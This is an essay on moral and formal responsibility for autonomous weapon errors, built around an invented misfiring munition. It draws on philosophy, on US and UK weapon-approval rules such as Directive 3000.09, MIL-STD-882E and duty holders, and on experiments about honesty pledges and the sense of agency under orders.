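Goetze begins with ordinary cases in which people take responsibility for what someone else did. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. We would think badly of parents who merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might. The parents aren't to blame, but they influence the child's behaviour so much that it is hard to say where their agency ends and the child's begins. Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement.

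Engineers are entangled with a system that learns, because they choose its training data, set its goals and decide when it has learned enough. Goetze also counts the military personnel and politicians who authorise a weapon as entangled. If the weapon wrongly kills a child, all of them owe the victims some response, even if nobody can show that any of them is to blame. They might apologise, offer compensation, explain what happened, change the system or stop working on such weapons. On this view, an engineer who doesn't sign the form still has this duty.

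Goetze thinks that entanglement is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity, and that weak entanglement gives people a reason to take responsibility but not an obligation. This works for parents, but in an army it could mean that a colonel who cares little about his profession owes the family less than one who is devoted to it. A colonel's power over the launch seems a better measure of what he owes.

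Goetze also draws on two philosophers who wrote about Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would find it disturbing if he felt no more than a bystander would. David Enoch argues that people can take responsibility for things at the edge of their agency, which he calls its penumbra, but not for things wholly unconnected with them, such as the movements of the planets. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of taking responsibility for more than what is clearly one's own fault. Kiener points out that this resembles the generosity of someone who makes sacrifices to help others.

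The comparison with generosity counts against requiring the lieutenant to sign. A lieutenant who visits the driver's family and apologises may be acting admirably, but an army does not make a lieutenant generous by ordering them to accept responsibility for its mistakes. Kiener thinks that accepting responsibility can be obligatory if the harm is severe and nobody else could do so meaningfully, but here the colonel, the engineer and the manufacturer all could.

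A duty to repair also has to be one the person can fulfill. The lieutenant can't pay for the truck or order trials in dust, so even a sincere promise to make things right would give the family very little. The state can pay, and the colonel may be able to get the trials done.

### The same sentence, signed twice

Consent can therefore create duties to explain and repair, and specific duties that a person may later be at fault for breaking, but only if the consent is good enough. Four questions test whether it is, and the first two come from conditions that Champagne and Tonkens set for a blank check.

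1. Did the signer know what they were accepting?
2. Could the signer refuse?
3. Did the signer get real authority in return? Prestige doesn't help anyone to prevent a massacre, but a signer who can change how the army uses the weapon can reduce the risk they are answering for.
4. Did the risk have limits? A blank check has none.

Suppose the colonel and the lieutenant both sign the sentence "I understand the munition's limitations and accept responsibility for its use."

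| | Colonel | Lieutenant |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Read that nobody had tested the munition in dust, and asked the engineer what might go wrong | Heard "400 trials, two errors" an hour before signing |
| Free to refuse | Could decline, or wait for trials in dust | Had an order to sign by 18:00 |
| Authority in return | Chooses the area, the hours and the number of launches | Carries out the launches |
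| Limits | 20 launches on one ridge on one night | Every launch by the unit for six months |

The lieutenant's answers are worse on all four, and the last row shows how much the scope matters. If the unit launches 300 munitions in six months, all in clear weather, and the error rate is 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. For the colonel's 20 launches it is about 10 per cent. The lieutenant, unlike the colonel, has therefore agreed to answer for a mistake that will probably happen, and it may be that neither of them has calculated the odds.

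The sentence therefore binds the colonel. He owes the family an explanation and whatever repair he can make, and he can no longer offer the excuse that he didn't know about the dust. Signing doesn't make him blameworthy if the launch was justified. The lieutenant gains nothing by signing the same sentence, which only gives the army a name for its file. Champagne and Tonkens discuss the possibility of a "problematic option", a choice that a person would have been better off never having to make. They don't think the blank check has to be one for a president. The form clearly is one for the lieutenant, because signing brings liability and refusing means disobeying an order.

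Rank alone does not determine whether it is fair to blame the signer. If a general has already promised the munition to a minister, the colonel may be free to refuse only in theory. A lieutenant who has read the full test report, may decline without penalty and signs for a single night could satisfy all four questions. Better paperwork can solve the problems with information and limits, but solving the other two requires changing what the lieutenant is allowed to do. The rules on who may refuse to sign differ between forces.

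A lieutenant whose consent fails the test is still responsible for launching into visible dust, because that responsibility comes from launching the weapon rather than from signing the form.

### Volunteers, commanders and captains

Defenders of the forms can say that soldiers volunteer, and that a risk of blame may seem minor beside the risk of death they accept when they enlist. But conscripts didn't volunteer, and someone who enlisted before the munition existed couldn't have known about its sensors. The example of medical consent also shows that a risk of death is different from a risk of blame. Kiener reports Champagne and Tonkens' argument that a patient who consents to an operation takes on some responsibility for its risks, and adds that the patient gives up the right to complain only if the doctors meet professional standards. By the same reasoning, a volunteer may have no complaint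 about the ordinary dangers of war but a strong one about an army that skipped the dust trials. The patient also accepts a risk to their own body, whereas the weapon endangers the truck driver, who agreed to nothing and on whose behalf the lieutenant can't consent.

A better reply is that military officers have always had to answer for what others do. Champagne and Tonkens point to Canadian military law and to the Nuremberg trials, where the courts held commanders partly responsible for their troops. But this tradition makes superiors answer for subordinates. It covers the colonel, and it covers the lieutenant with respect to the soldiers in the unit. The lieutenant's form instead makes a junior officer answer for an engineer's omission and a colonel's decision.

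The example of the captain who answers for the ship is a special case of this reply. Much of what we expect from captains fits Kiener's strict answerability, since a captain must account for a collision even if a junior officer caused it while the captain slept. The colonel resembles the captain because he decides whether the munition flies at all. The lieutenant is more like the junior officer on watch, who answers for steering badly but not for the owner's decision to send out a ship with a faulty rudder.

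### If responsibility is shared

All these arguments are about whether one person can take on responsibility, but several people made the launch possible. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) thinks that they are jointly responsible.

In Seumas Miller's example of a joint action, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew confirms this from close-up video, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each of them deliberately does one part, believing that together they will achieve an end they all share. Miller thinks each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the result. On his view, only the individuals carry this responsibility, not the group as a separate being.

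Joint responsibility need not be equal. He allows that an operator may have diminished moral responsibility, and that commanders would, other things being equal, deserve heavier punishment than their subordinates. He also thinks that armies can close responsibility gaps by redesigning posts, because a new role can give its holder moral duties that nobody had before. His view therefore leaves room for formal acceptance, but the army must first design the role properly, including the information and powers it gives its holder. He would not allow the invented munition in any case, since he argues for prohibiting weapons that nobody can override after launch.

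His account works well for an attack that goes as planned. The truck case is harder, because everyone shared the aim of destroying armour and nobody intended to hit the truck. He can still say that those who knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unpredictable are responsible for the bad results of deploying it, but that again raises the question of what each of them knew.

Other philosophers treat an organisation as an agent in its own right. One reason is a voting puzzle associated with Philip Pettit. Suppose a board of three will approve the munition only if it is accurate, necessary and safe for nearby civilians. One member doubts its accuracy, another its necessity and the third its safety, so each opposes approval. But if the board votes on the three points separately, each point passes by two votes to one and the board approves the munition. The chair then signs a decision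 that every member, including the chair, thinks is wrong. It would be odd to say the signature makes the decision the chair's own. But the members may still be at fault for adopting that way of voting or for failing to speak up when they saw the result.

Shared responsibility does leave the driver's family with many people to hold responsible. In the later article *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that the problem with AI is an "abundance" of responsible people rather than a gap, and that this abundance is difficult to handle in practice. His earlier paper suggested that a signature could help in that situation. Even if there is no gap, one member of a group could take over responsibility as its "primary holder", so that the victims know whom to approach.

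Handing over responsibility in this way would be dangerous if the others no longer had to answer for what they did. The lieutenant would become a scapegoat, conveniently taking most of the blame while everyone else escaped scrutiny. It would be safer for the signature to add a duty without removing anyone else's. The colonel could sign as the person who must meet the family, obtain the engineer's account and the test records, and explain how the decisions fitted together. The engineer, the manufacturer and the lieutenant would still answer for their own parts.

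## What weapon approval forms require of the people who sign

The lieutenant in the invented case signs one sentence at an hour's notice. Real approval systems are more elaborate, and most signers far outrank a lieutenant. Whether they could meet the tracing condition depends on what evidence they see, whether they can refuse, and whether they understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for what the weapon does.

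### Senior review in the United States

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding (making it available for operations). The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, a civilian, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

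Before development the officials look mainly at designs and plans. They must verify, for example, that the design keeps attacks within the time and area that the commander intends, and that the weapon will otherwise break off or ask an operator what to do. Before fielding they need results. Among other things, they must verify that:

- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it
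- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- somebody will watch for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail
- operators and commanders have training that explains its limits, and use that training
- lawyers have finished reviewing whether it is legal

An honest check of the testing would delay approval of the hypothetical munition, because trials held only in clear weather are not realistic for a dusty country.

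But the officials don't run the tests. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon office that receives these requests, told Breaking Defense that a working group gathers the information and assembles a "paper package" for the senior reviewers. Its members come from the testing, research, AI and legal offices, so one of them may well ask about dust. The under secretaries will learn the answer only if it gets into the package. They are in much the same position as the colonel with his summary, but they have better staff and far more power. They can refuse to let the military develop or field the weapon, and they could easily insist on more trials.

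It is less clear what their approval makes them answerable for. The directive's ethical principles say department personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". In the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, Chris Jenks, a law professor who advised on the principles, quotes a version from the department's advisory board that also makes people responsible for "outcomes". The directive omits that word. An under secretary could reasonably conclude that approval makes them responsible for a careful review but not for the truck.

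### Duties without a signature

The directive requires few signatures from people below the under secretaries. People who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and must follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, but the directive does not require them to sign an acceptance of responsibility. An acceptance form like the lieutenant's would have to come from the service or the unit.

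The directive does require the heads of the armed services, or of whichever agency owns the weapon, to certify that the weapon's operators have had training in what it can do and in exercising judgement over it. The lieutenant doesn't write this certificate about the lieutenant's training, but after an accident the army could offer it, like the lieutenant's own form, as proof that the lieutenant knew enough.

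A training certificate is weak proof that the person signing knows enough to control the weapon. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists three ways people lose control through lack of knowledge: they don't understand the system, they trust it too much, or they know too little about the place where it is working. Good training may deal with the first two, but it can't cover the conditions on a particular night, such as whether there will be dust over a farm road.

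The directive also requires combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run US operations in each region, to use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. This rule connects the people who approve a weapon with the people who use it. It would forbid launches in dust if the approval covered only clear weather, but a commander could follow it and still hit the truck if the approval didn't mention the weather.

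### Weapons that skip the review

The military decides how to classify each weapon, and only some classes need senior review. A basic difficulty with this, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, is that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The directive exempts from senior review semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole type of target, such as a model of tank. If the army intends the munition only for attacks on columns that an operator has already identified, it could classify the munition as semi-autonomous and avoid the review. If the army also wants the munition to look for any armour in an area, it needs the review. In both cases, the munition has the same sensors and the same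 risk of mistaking a truck for armour in dust.

Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt if they target equipment and an operator can intervene. Pentagon guidance must require officials to document the reasons for each exemption before development and again before fielding. Whoever signs that document decides that no under secretary has to review the weapon, but the directive doesn't specify the signer's rank.

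The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive a required review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this one of the policy's significant loopholes, but a waiver does leave a very senior person plainly responsible for skipping the checks. Human Rights Watch also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that the department had not yet required a review of any weapon. The military may have had no weapon that needed one, or it may have classified its weapons in ways that avoided review. Reviews may have taken place since.

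### Pressure to approve faster

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. When the memorandum came out in June, AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as current. An update could change who signs and what they must verify.

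Under the memorandum's section on accountability, commanders at every level "remain responsible and accountable". The obligations in that section concern free speech, surveillance, privacy and the civil liberties of Americans. It doesn't cover who is responsible when a weapon kills the wrong person abroad. The memorandum also orders new training on the abilities and limits of AI, which could help officers understand what they approve.

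A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows more directly how speed can affect signatures. It covers weapons and sensors for stopping enemy drones, and Hegseth reissued it in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, its main provisions include:

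- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.
- Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.
- Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- If one service or agency has already cleared something, others must use its paperwork to speed up their own approvals.
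- Lawyers should review a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

An official who refuses to approve a system because nobody has tested it in dust puts the warning on record and sends it to people who can act on it. But if refusing takes a page of reasons and approving takes only a signature, busy officials will have one more reason to approve. The rule against repeated reviews depends on somebody noticing what has changed. Moving a weapon from a clear climate to a dusty one is surely a material change, but the first reviewers may never have written down that the original climate was clear.

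Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of US doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the military moves to monitoring, nobody will separately approve each attack beforehand, so the earlier approvals will matter more.

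### The rank that accepts a hazard

The under secretaries approve a weapon as a whole, but safety engineers divide its dangers into separate hazards, and somebody has to accept the risk that remains from each one. The US military does this under a safety standard called MIL-STD-882E. Engineers rate how severe an accident would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how probable it is, from improbable to frequent. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

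Higher risks require a more senior signer. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, the service's head of acquisition accepts high risks. A program executive officer, usually a general or senior civilian who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious ones. The programme manager, often a colonel, can accept medium and low ones. These officials must accept the risk before the military exposes people to the hazard.

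Before an official accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the people who will use the weapon must formally agree. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing, quotes this requirement and adds that the representative takes part throughout the weapon's life. The standard also requires the representative to be of similar rank to the official accepting the risk.

Under these rules, the colonel would not have made the decision about the invented munition. A wrong engagement could kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic. In the standard's example scale, an accident is "occasional" if its probability over the life of an item is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The munition flies once, and its error rate in clear weather is 0.5 per cent, or one in 200, so a wrong engagement is occasional. A catastrophic and occasional hazard is high risk, and the decision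 to accept it would belong to the head of acquisition.

The engineers might argue that only one wrong engagement in 20 would kill anybody, since many of the wrong objects would be rocks or abandoned vehicles. The probability of a death would then be one in 4,000 per flight. That would lower the hazard's probability rating to "remote" and the risk to serious, and the decision would pass down to a program executive officer. With 1,000 munitions, though, the chance of at least one death would be about 22 per cent. The colonel could accept the risk as a program manager only if the probability were below one in a million. By the formula used for the dust trials, showing that would take about 3.7 million flights without an error. Nobody will run those trials, so such a low rating would have to rest on engineering argument, and whoever makes the argument helps decide how senior the signer will be.

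Dust is a harder case because there are no figures for it. The engineers would have to estimate the probability, and a careful engineer would surely put it above the rate for clear weather. But the rules concern *known* hazards. If the engineers don't enter dust as a hazard, nobody has to accept it, and the file will look the same as if dust were harmless.

If accident reports or user complaints show, after a unit receives the weapon, that a risk is higher than people thought, an official with the right authority must accept the revised risk. The programme therefore remains responsible for risk from the design after delivery, and the lieutenant's form doesn't change that. The user representative speaks for the soldiers who will launch the munition, but no one in the process represents people who drive past, such as the truck driver.

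### When a unit takes the weapon

The US Army has a further step called materiel release, in which it certifies that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before units receive it. An urgent release lets a commander with a pressing need receive the equipment before the army has finished certifying it. The commander accepts the equipment's known shortcomings in writing.

This is the American approval most like the lieutenant's form, but it is considerably fairer. The signer is a commander who wanted the equipment, can refuse it, and controls how the unit will use it, so some of the responsibility does move to that person. As with the colonel's risk acceptance, how much should move depends on whether the list of shortcomings includes dust or only "testing incomplete".

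In July 2025 Hegseth issued a memorandum that delegated authority to colonels and Navy captains, who hold the same grade, to buy and test small drones for their own forces. It treated such drones as consumable supplies, more like ammunition than aircraft. Drones that choose their own targets remained subject to Directive 3000.09, which defines fielding as making a weapon available for operations, however the military acquired it. A colonel who bought such a drone would still need the senior review before using it in combat, unless an exemption or a waiver applied.

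Local buying could help with the tracing condition, because a colonel who buys a drone, watches the trials and sets the limits on its use has a good chance of understanding it and feeling responsible for it. But a unit can afford only a limited number of trials. If soldiers fly 20 drones and see no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 17 per cent, by the same 95 per cent standard as before. Local testing may teach a colonel a lot about how a drone behaves in local dust, but it is a poor way to find rare errors.

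### British duty holders and the approval of AI

The British armed forces assign responsibility for risk to particular posts. After the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006, the military aviation rules introduced duty holders, who are personally responsible for the risk to life from flying under their command. Normally a station commander or an officer of similar rank is the duty holder closest to the flying, with a two-star officer above them and the head of the service at the top. Duty holders must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable and judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If it isn't, they must refer it to the next level or stop the flying.

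The duty holder system comes much closer to meeting the tracing condition than a signature on one day does. The duty lasts as long as the officer holds the post, so it covers what the officer learns later as well as what was in the file at the start. The person who answers for the risk also has the power to stop the activity. But the system grew out of aviation safety, and it mainly deals with accidents that hurt crews and the public. If a munition worked as designed and killed someone in a truck in another country, the armed forces might treat the death as a matter for the law of war and never ask the duty holder about it. Duty holders also depend on engineers to tell them about hazards.

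The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* addresses that last problem. It says that safety managers of defence projects should match the contractor's detailed evidence to each hazard in the project's hazard log, so that managers at the right level can review it. If the log listed "dust" with no evidence beside it, the colonel would almost certainly notice. The guidance also says that the military sometimes has to expose its personnel to risks that a civilian employer would not tolerate, and it requires those decisions to come from "the appropriate level of seniority". Like the American user's concurrence, this requirement concerns risk to a military's own people.

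Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a policy on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Projects with greater ethical risk need more senior approval, and the gravest go beyond the service concerned to the top of the ministry. This resembles the American hazard levels, but a system that rarely malfunctions can still carry high ethical risk, for example if it encourages operators to approve targets without thinking. In both schemes, the first risk rating determines who must approve a project, so if the project team underrates the risk, the senior approver won't see the project.

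### What the UN talks have settled

International agreement on autonomous weapons is much less specific than either country's rules. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose member states agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They also agreed that autonomous weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command, but did not say who in that chain must sign, at what rank or on what evidence. An expert group has since worked on elements of a possible new agreement for the convention's review conference in late 2026. Member states decide by consensus, so states with very different procedures would all have to accept anything more detailed.

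Jenks thinks the 2019 principle is easy to misread. A machine can't bear responsibility, but it doesn't follow that a human will be to blame for every mistake. He imagines two strikes under one commander. In the first, a human pilot mistakes a school for a command post, and in the second, an AI system makes the same mistake about another school. There may be nobody criminally liable for the pilot's mistake if it was honest and reasonable, and investigators of combat incidents often can't establish who was responsible. If we insist on a culprit only when the AI system makes the mistake, we hold people who work with machines to a harsher standard.

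He also points out that much of the risk is fixed before a commander gets the weapon, because its makers have built their own tolerance for mistakes into it. A commander may be far more cautious than they were and have no way of knowing. Jenks discusses Geoffrey Corn's proposal to deal with this through "procurement or acquisition accountability". People who test a weapon would be criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that it might mistake a school for a command post, and failed to reduce the risk when they could have. In the invented case, this would apply to the engineer who kept quiet, and perhaps to whoever decided to skip the dust trials.

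### Grading the approvals

The table shows how well each approval meets the two parts of the tracing condition. "Strong" for understanding means the rules should put the signer in a position to know about a hazard such as dust. "Strong" for responsibility means the signer should expect to answer personally for the harm. These are judgements about the rules, and an individual signer could do better or worse depending on how careful they are.

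| Approval | Who signs | What they attest or accept | Can they refuse? | After transfer to a unit | Understanding | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, before development | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman | Design and test plans are adequate | Yes | Combatant commanders must keep to the approval | Partial | Partial |
| Directive 3000.09, before fielding | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman | Testing, training and legal review are adequate | Yes | Same | Partial | Partial |
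| Directive 3000.09, operator training | Head of the service or agency | Operators have had the training | Yes | Operators must use appropriate care | Weak | Weak |
| MIL-STD-882E, high and serious risks | Head of acquisition or program executive officer | The remaining risk is acceptable | Yes | Stays with the programme | Strong for known hazards | Partial |
| MIL-STD-882E, user's concurrence | Representative of similar rank | Users agree to the risk | Yes | Continues through the weapon's life | Partial | Partial |
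| MIL-STD-882E, medium and low risks | Programme manager | The remaining risk is acceptable | Yes | Stays with the programme | Strong for known hazards | Partial |
| Urgent materiel release | Receiving commander | The known shortcomings are acceptable | Yes, by declining the equipment | Partly moves to the commander | Partial | Strong |
| British duty holder | Station commander up to service chief | Risk to life is tolerable | Yes, and can stop the flying | Stays with the post | Strong for known hazards | Strong, but mainly for accidents |
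| JSP 936 | More senior as ethical risk rises | The ethical risk is acceptable | Yes | Depends on the project | Partial | Partial |
| July 2025 drone memorandum | Colonel or Navy captain | The unit should buy the drone | Yes | Buyer also commands the users | Partial | Partial |
| 2019 UN principles | Nobody in particular | Nothing | Does not apply | Humans stay responsible | None required | Stated only in general |

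Most of the people in the table are senior, and most sign for the design or for the decision to field the weapon. The American rules require juniors to use it with "appropriate care" but don't require their signatures. This should make it harder for an army to use a lieutenant's signature to shift blame from a general. But a unit could still create its own form, and prosecutors could still accuse a lieutenant of failing to take appropriate care.

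Hardly anyone signs for both the design and a particular use. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman approve the weapon at both stages and consider how the military intends to use it, but they don't decide on particular launches. The combatant commander is responsible for use and has to respect the test results, but signs nothing under the directive. The duty holder comes closest to signing for both, followed by the commander who accepts an urgent release. An advance control directive would deliberately combine the two responsibilities, since the commander who sets the limits would also have worked through the test evidence.

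A reorganisation that Hegseth ordered on 30 September 2026 might narrow the gap. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small office for unmanned systems will design a way of buying weapons that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing. The Army is to put one executive in charge of buying autonomous systems. Operators who work with developers have more chances to hear about dust, but rapid testing may mean that fewer people have looked for it.

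### Whether each signature adds accountability

Counting signatures is a poor way to compare these systems. In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) borrows an idea from computer security, where a system's "attack surface" is the extent to which hackers can get in. A military's accountability surface is the extent to which people involved in using force can be held accountable for undue harm. He asks whether a given technology makes that surface larger or smaller, and he wants the answer to reflect what happens in practice, not only an army's account of its own procedures.

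We can apply the same test to a signature by asking whom an inquiry could hold to account only because of it. The formal acceptance of a high risk does well, because it gives the inquiry a senior person who considered a particular hazard and could have stopped the weapon. Without it, the head of acquisition could say that safety was a matter for the engineers. The user representative's agreement adds a person with a different duty, which is to know how soldiers will actually use the weapon.

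The operator's training certificate is a poor way to assign responsibility. It gives an inquiry a reason to blame the lieutenant who operated the weapon, but very little reason to question the service head who issued the certificate, who certified thousands of people and knew none of them. If the inquiry stops at the lieutenant because of the certificate, fewer people come under scrutiny despite the extra paperwork.

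In 2018 a diagram at the UN talks, known as the sunrise chart, showed people making decisions at every stage of a weapon's life, from development to use. It suggested that more points of human control would mean more accountability. Holland Michel warns that more points may instead make it harder to work out who is responsible, especially when several automated tools contribute to one attack. An analyst's software may wrongly identify a building, and a planner's software may then overvalue it as a target. The commander at the end has no way to detect the original mistake, and everyone in the chain could have signed honestly.

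Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues for examining the whole life of a weapon. In her example, a drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It asks the operator for permission to strike. When the operator hesitates, the drone attacks without an answer and kills six noncombatants. Public debate focuses on whether the operator had control, but she thinks people should also ask about the designers and the planner who allowed the drone to strike by itself in remote areas.

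The planner would be easy to miss in the table because the forms cover whether a weapon is fit for use, and sometimes whether a unit should have it, while the decision to let it attack in a certain area may be only a line in an operational order. Trabucco doesn't claim that these stages together amount to meaningful human control. For accountability, though, a signature from the planner would probably add more than another from the operator.

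She also shows why the wording of a summary matters to anyone who signs it. An operator who reads that a target has a 95 per cent chance of being an enemy may react differently from one who reads that it has a one-in-twenty chance of not being one. The colonel's summary could likewise report either 99.5 per cent accuracy or one wrong engagement in 200 launches. Both are correct for clear weather, but he may be more likely to ask questions about the second.

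Holland Michel recommends that militaries list all the ways in which a system or its user could fail, and ask of each failure, "With whom would the buck stop?" For the munition, part of the list might be:

- It mistakes a truck for armour in dust. The official who accepted that hazard answers for it, if the engineer listed the hazard. If not, the engineer and the test manager have to explain why.
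- It makes the same mistake in clear weather. Whoever accepted the 0.5 per cent error rate answers for the risk.
- It attacks outside its permitted area because somebody entered the wrong coordinates. The person who entered them and the person who should have checked them both have questions to answer.
- It does something that no test could reasonably have revealed. There may be nobody to blame, but somebody still owes the driver's family an explanation.

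The last case, in which nobody knew about the problem, is the hardest. Holland Michel thinks it would be unfair to blame engineers who acted in good faith and unreasonable to blame a user who could not have detected the problem. For the reasons Kiener gives, signing a form changes neither judgment, but the form can settle beforehand who will explain what went wrong.

Holland Michel also wants governments to be open about this, because he thinks accountability systems hidden from the public are unlikely to work well. The review package, the hazard log and the reasons for an exemption are mostly internal documents. If the driver's family can't find out that a program executive officer accepted the risk, the officer's signature adds to the accountability surface only to the extent that the army chooses to use that signature.

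## What signing does to the signer's knowledge and sense of responsibility

Signing could also do some good before anything goes wrong. An officer about to sign for a weapon may read the file more carefully, ask about the weather, or start to think of the launch as their own decision. If signing reliably had this effect, it would help create the understanding and ownership that the tracing condition requires, and it would weaken the claim that an official duty can't guarantee either. The nearest experiments involve students, job applications and electric shocks, and none tested a weapon sign-off.

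### Honesty pledges

For several years the best-known evidence that signing changes conduct came from a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It claimed that people cheat less when they sign a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. It proposed that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat. Governments redesigned forms in response to the paper.

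The five researchers who published the claim in 2012 later joined a team that tested it again. As Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) explain in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, the 2012 paper rested on three experiments. In two of them, with 101 and 60 participants, people did puzzles for money and reported their own scores and travel expenses on a mock tax form, while the researchers secretly knew the true scores. In the third, 13,488 car insurance customers reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty.

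The new team ran six experiments with 5,794 people in total. In five of them, each with between 408 and 2,522 participants, people reported dice rolls or solved word puzzles. Some of the puzzles had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved too many had to be lying. Signing first made no detectable difference in these five. The sixth repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times as many as before, and the team fixed its analysis in advance. In 2012, signing first lowered claimed scores by about one standard deviation, but this time the difference was about 0.04 of a standard deviation.

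The team also re-examined the insurance data. The two groups' odometer readings had differed by more than 15,000 miles before anyone signed, which should not happen if the forms were assigned at random. In 2021 the journal retracted the 2012 paper after the research blog Data Colada published evidence that the insurance data had been fabricated.

Kristal and colleagues say they can't settle whether signing is better than not signing at all. In *Collective Honesty?*, 9 of 23 people who signed nothing exaggerated their puzzle scores, compared with 2 of 20 who signed at the top of the form. If one more signer had cheated, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* is stronger evidence because it draws on seven large studies with plans registered in advance. It concludes that written honesty oaths might reduce cheating,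 but only slightly.

Even a pledge that always made people honest would do little to improve a signer's knowledge of the munition. The people in these experiments knew how many puzzles they had solved, and the pledge could only encourage them to report the number truthfully. A lieutenant who doesn't know that nobody tested the munition in dust can honestly sign for it. At best, the pledge might stop the lieutenant from falsely certifying that they had read the manual.

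### Signing under orders

The lieutenant in the invented case had an order to sign by 18:00. Experiments on obedience suggest that an order can weaken the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. Asking people about this feeling is unreliable because, as *Obedience induces agentic shifts* points out, someone who has caused harm may claim to have felt little agency in order to escape blame. Researchers therefore often use a timing test. A person presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they acted voluntarily, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

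Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used this test in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, with volunteers from Belgium's military academy, ordinary soldiers and civilian students. One volunteer could earn money by giving another a real, painful electric shock. In some rounds the volunteer chose freely, and in others the experimenter gave an order. The two then swapped roles. In an earlier experiment with civilians, the average estimate was 367 milliseconds after a free choice and 426 milliseconds after an order.

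Because people use such scales differently, the researchers expressed each person's estimates as standard deviations from that person's average. Lower scores mean stronger agency.

- Civilian students (39 people) scored −0.17 when they chose freely and 0.11 under orders.
- First-year officer cadets (38 people) scored −0.03 when they chose freely, and orders made no significant difference.
- Senior cadets (30 people), who had trained for about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant, scored −0.13 when they chose freely and 0.09 under orders.
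- Privates (27 people), who had served about as long as the senior cadets, scored −0.01 when they chose freely, and orders again made no significant difference.

The new cadets and the privates seemed to feel about as little agency when choosing freely as when obeying orders. The senior cadets' results resembled those of civilians. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which stresses accountability, may restore the sense of agency that the military hierarchy reduces.

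This partly supports the view that ownership comes from training and experience. But the researchers compared different people rather than following the same cadets for five years. The senior cadets also had university degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate, and the gap between senior and junior cadets in the free rounds narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers did check whether cadets with a strong sense of agency were simply more likely to stay in the army, and found that the first-year cadets who left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

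The most important result for the lieutenant is that five years of officer training didn't prevent the drop under orders. When told what to do, the senior cadets did not do significantly better than anyone else on the timing test. The team's other measure, the brain's response to the tone, was more encouraging. This response indicates how fully a person processes the result of their action.

| Group | Brain response, free choice (microvolts) | Brain response, under orders (microvolts) |
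|---|---|---|
| Junior cadets | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Senior cadets | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Privates | 7.8 | 6.9 |

The senior cadets' brains responded as strongly when they followed orders as when they chose freely. So an officer who signs under orders may still notice the consequences but feel less like the person who caused them.

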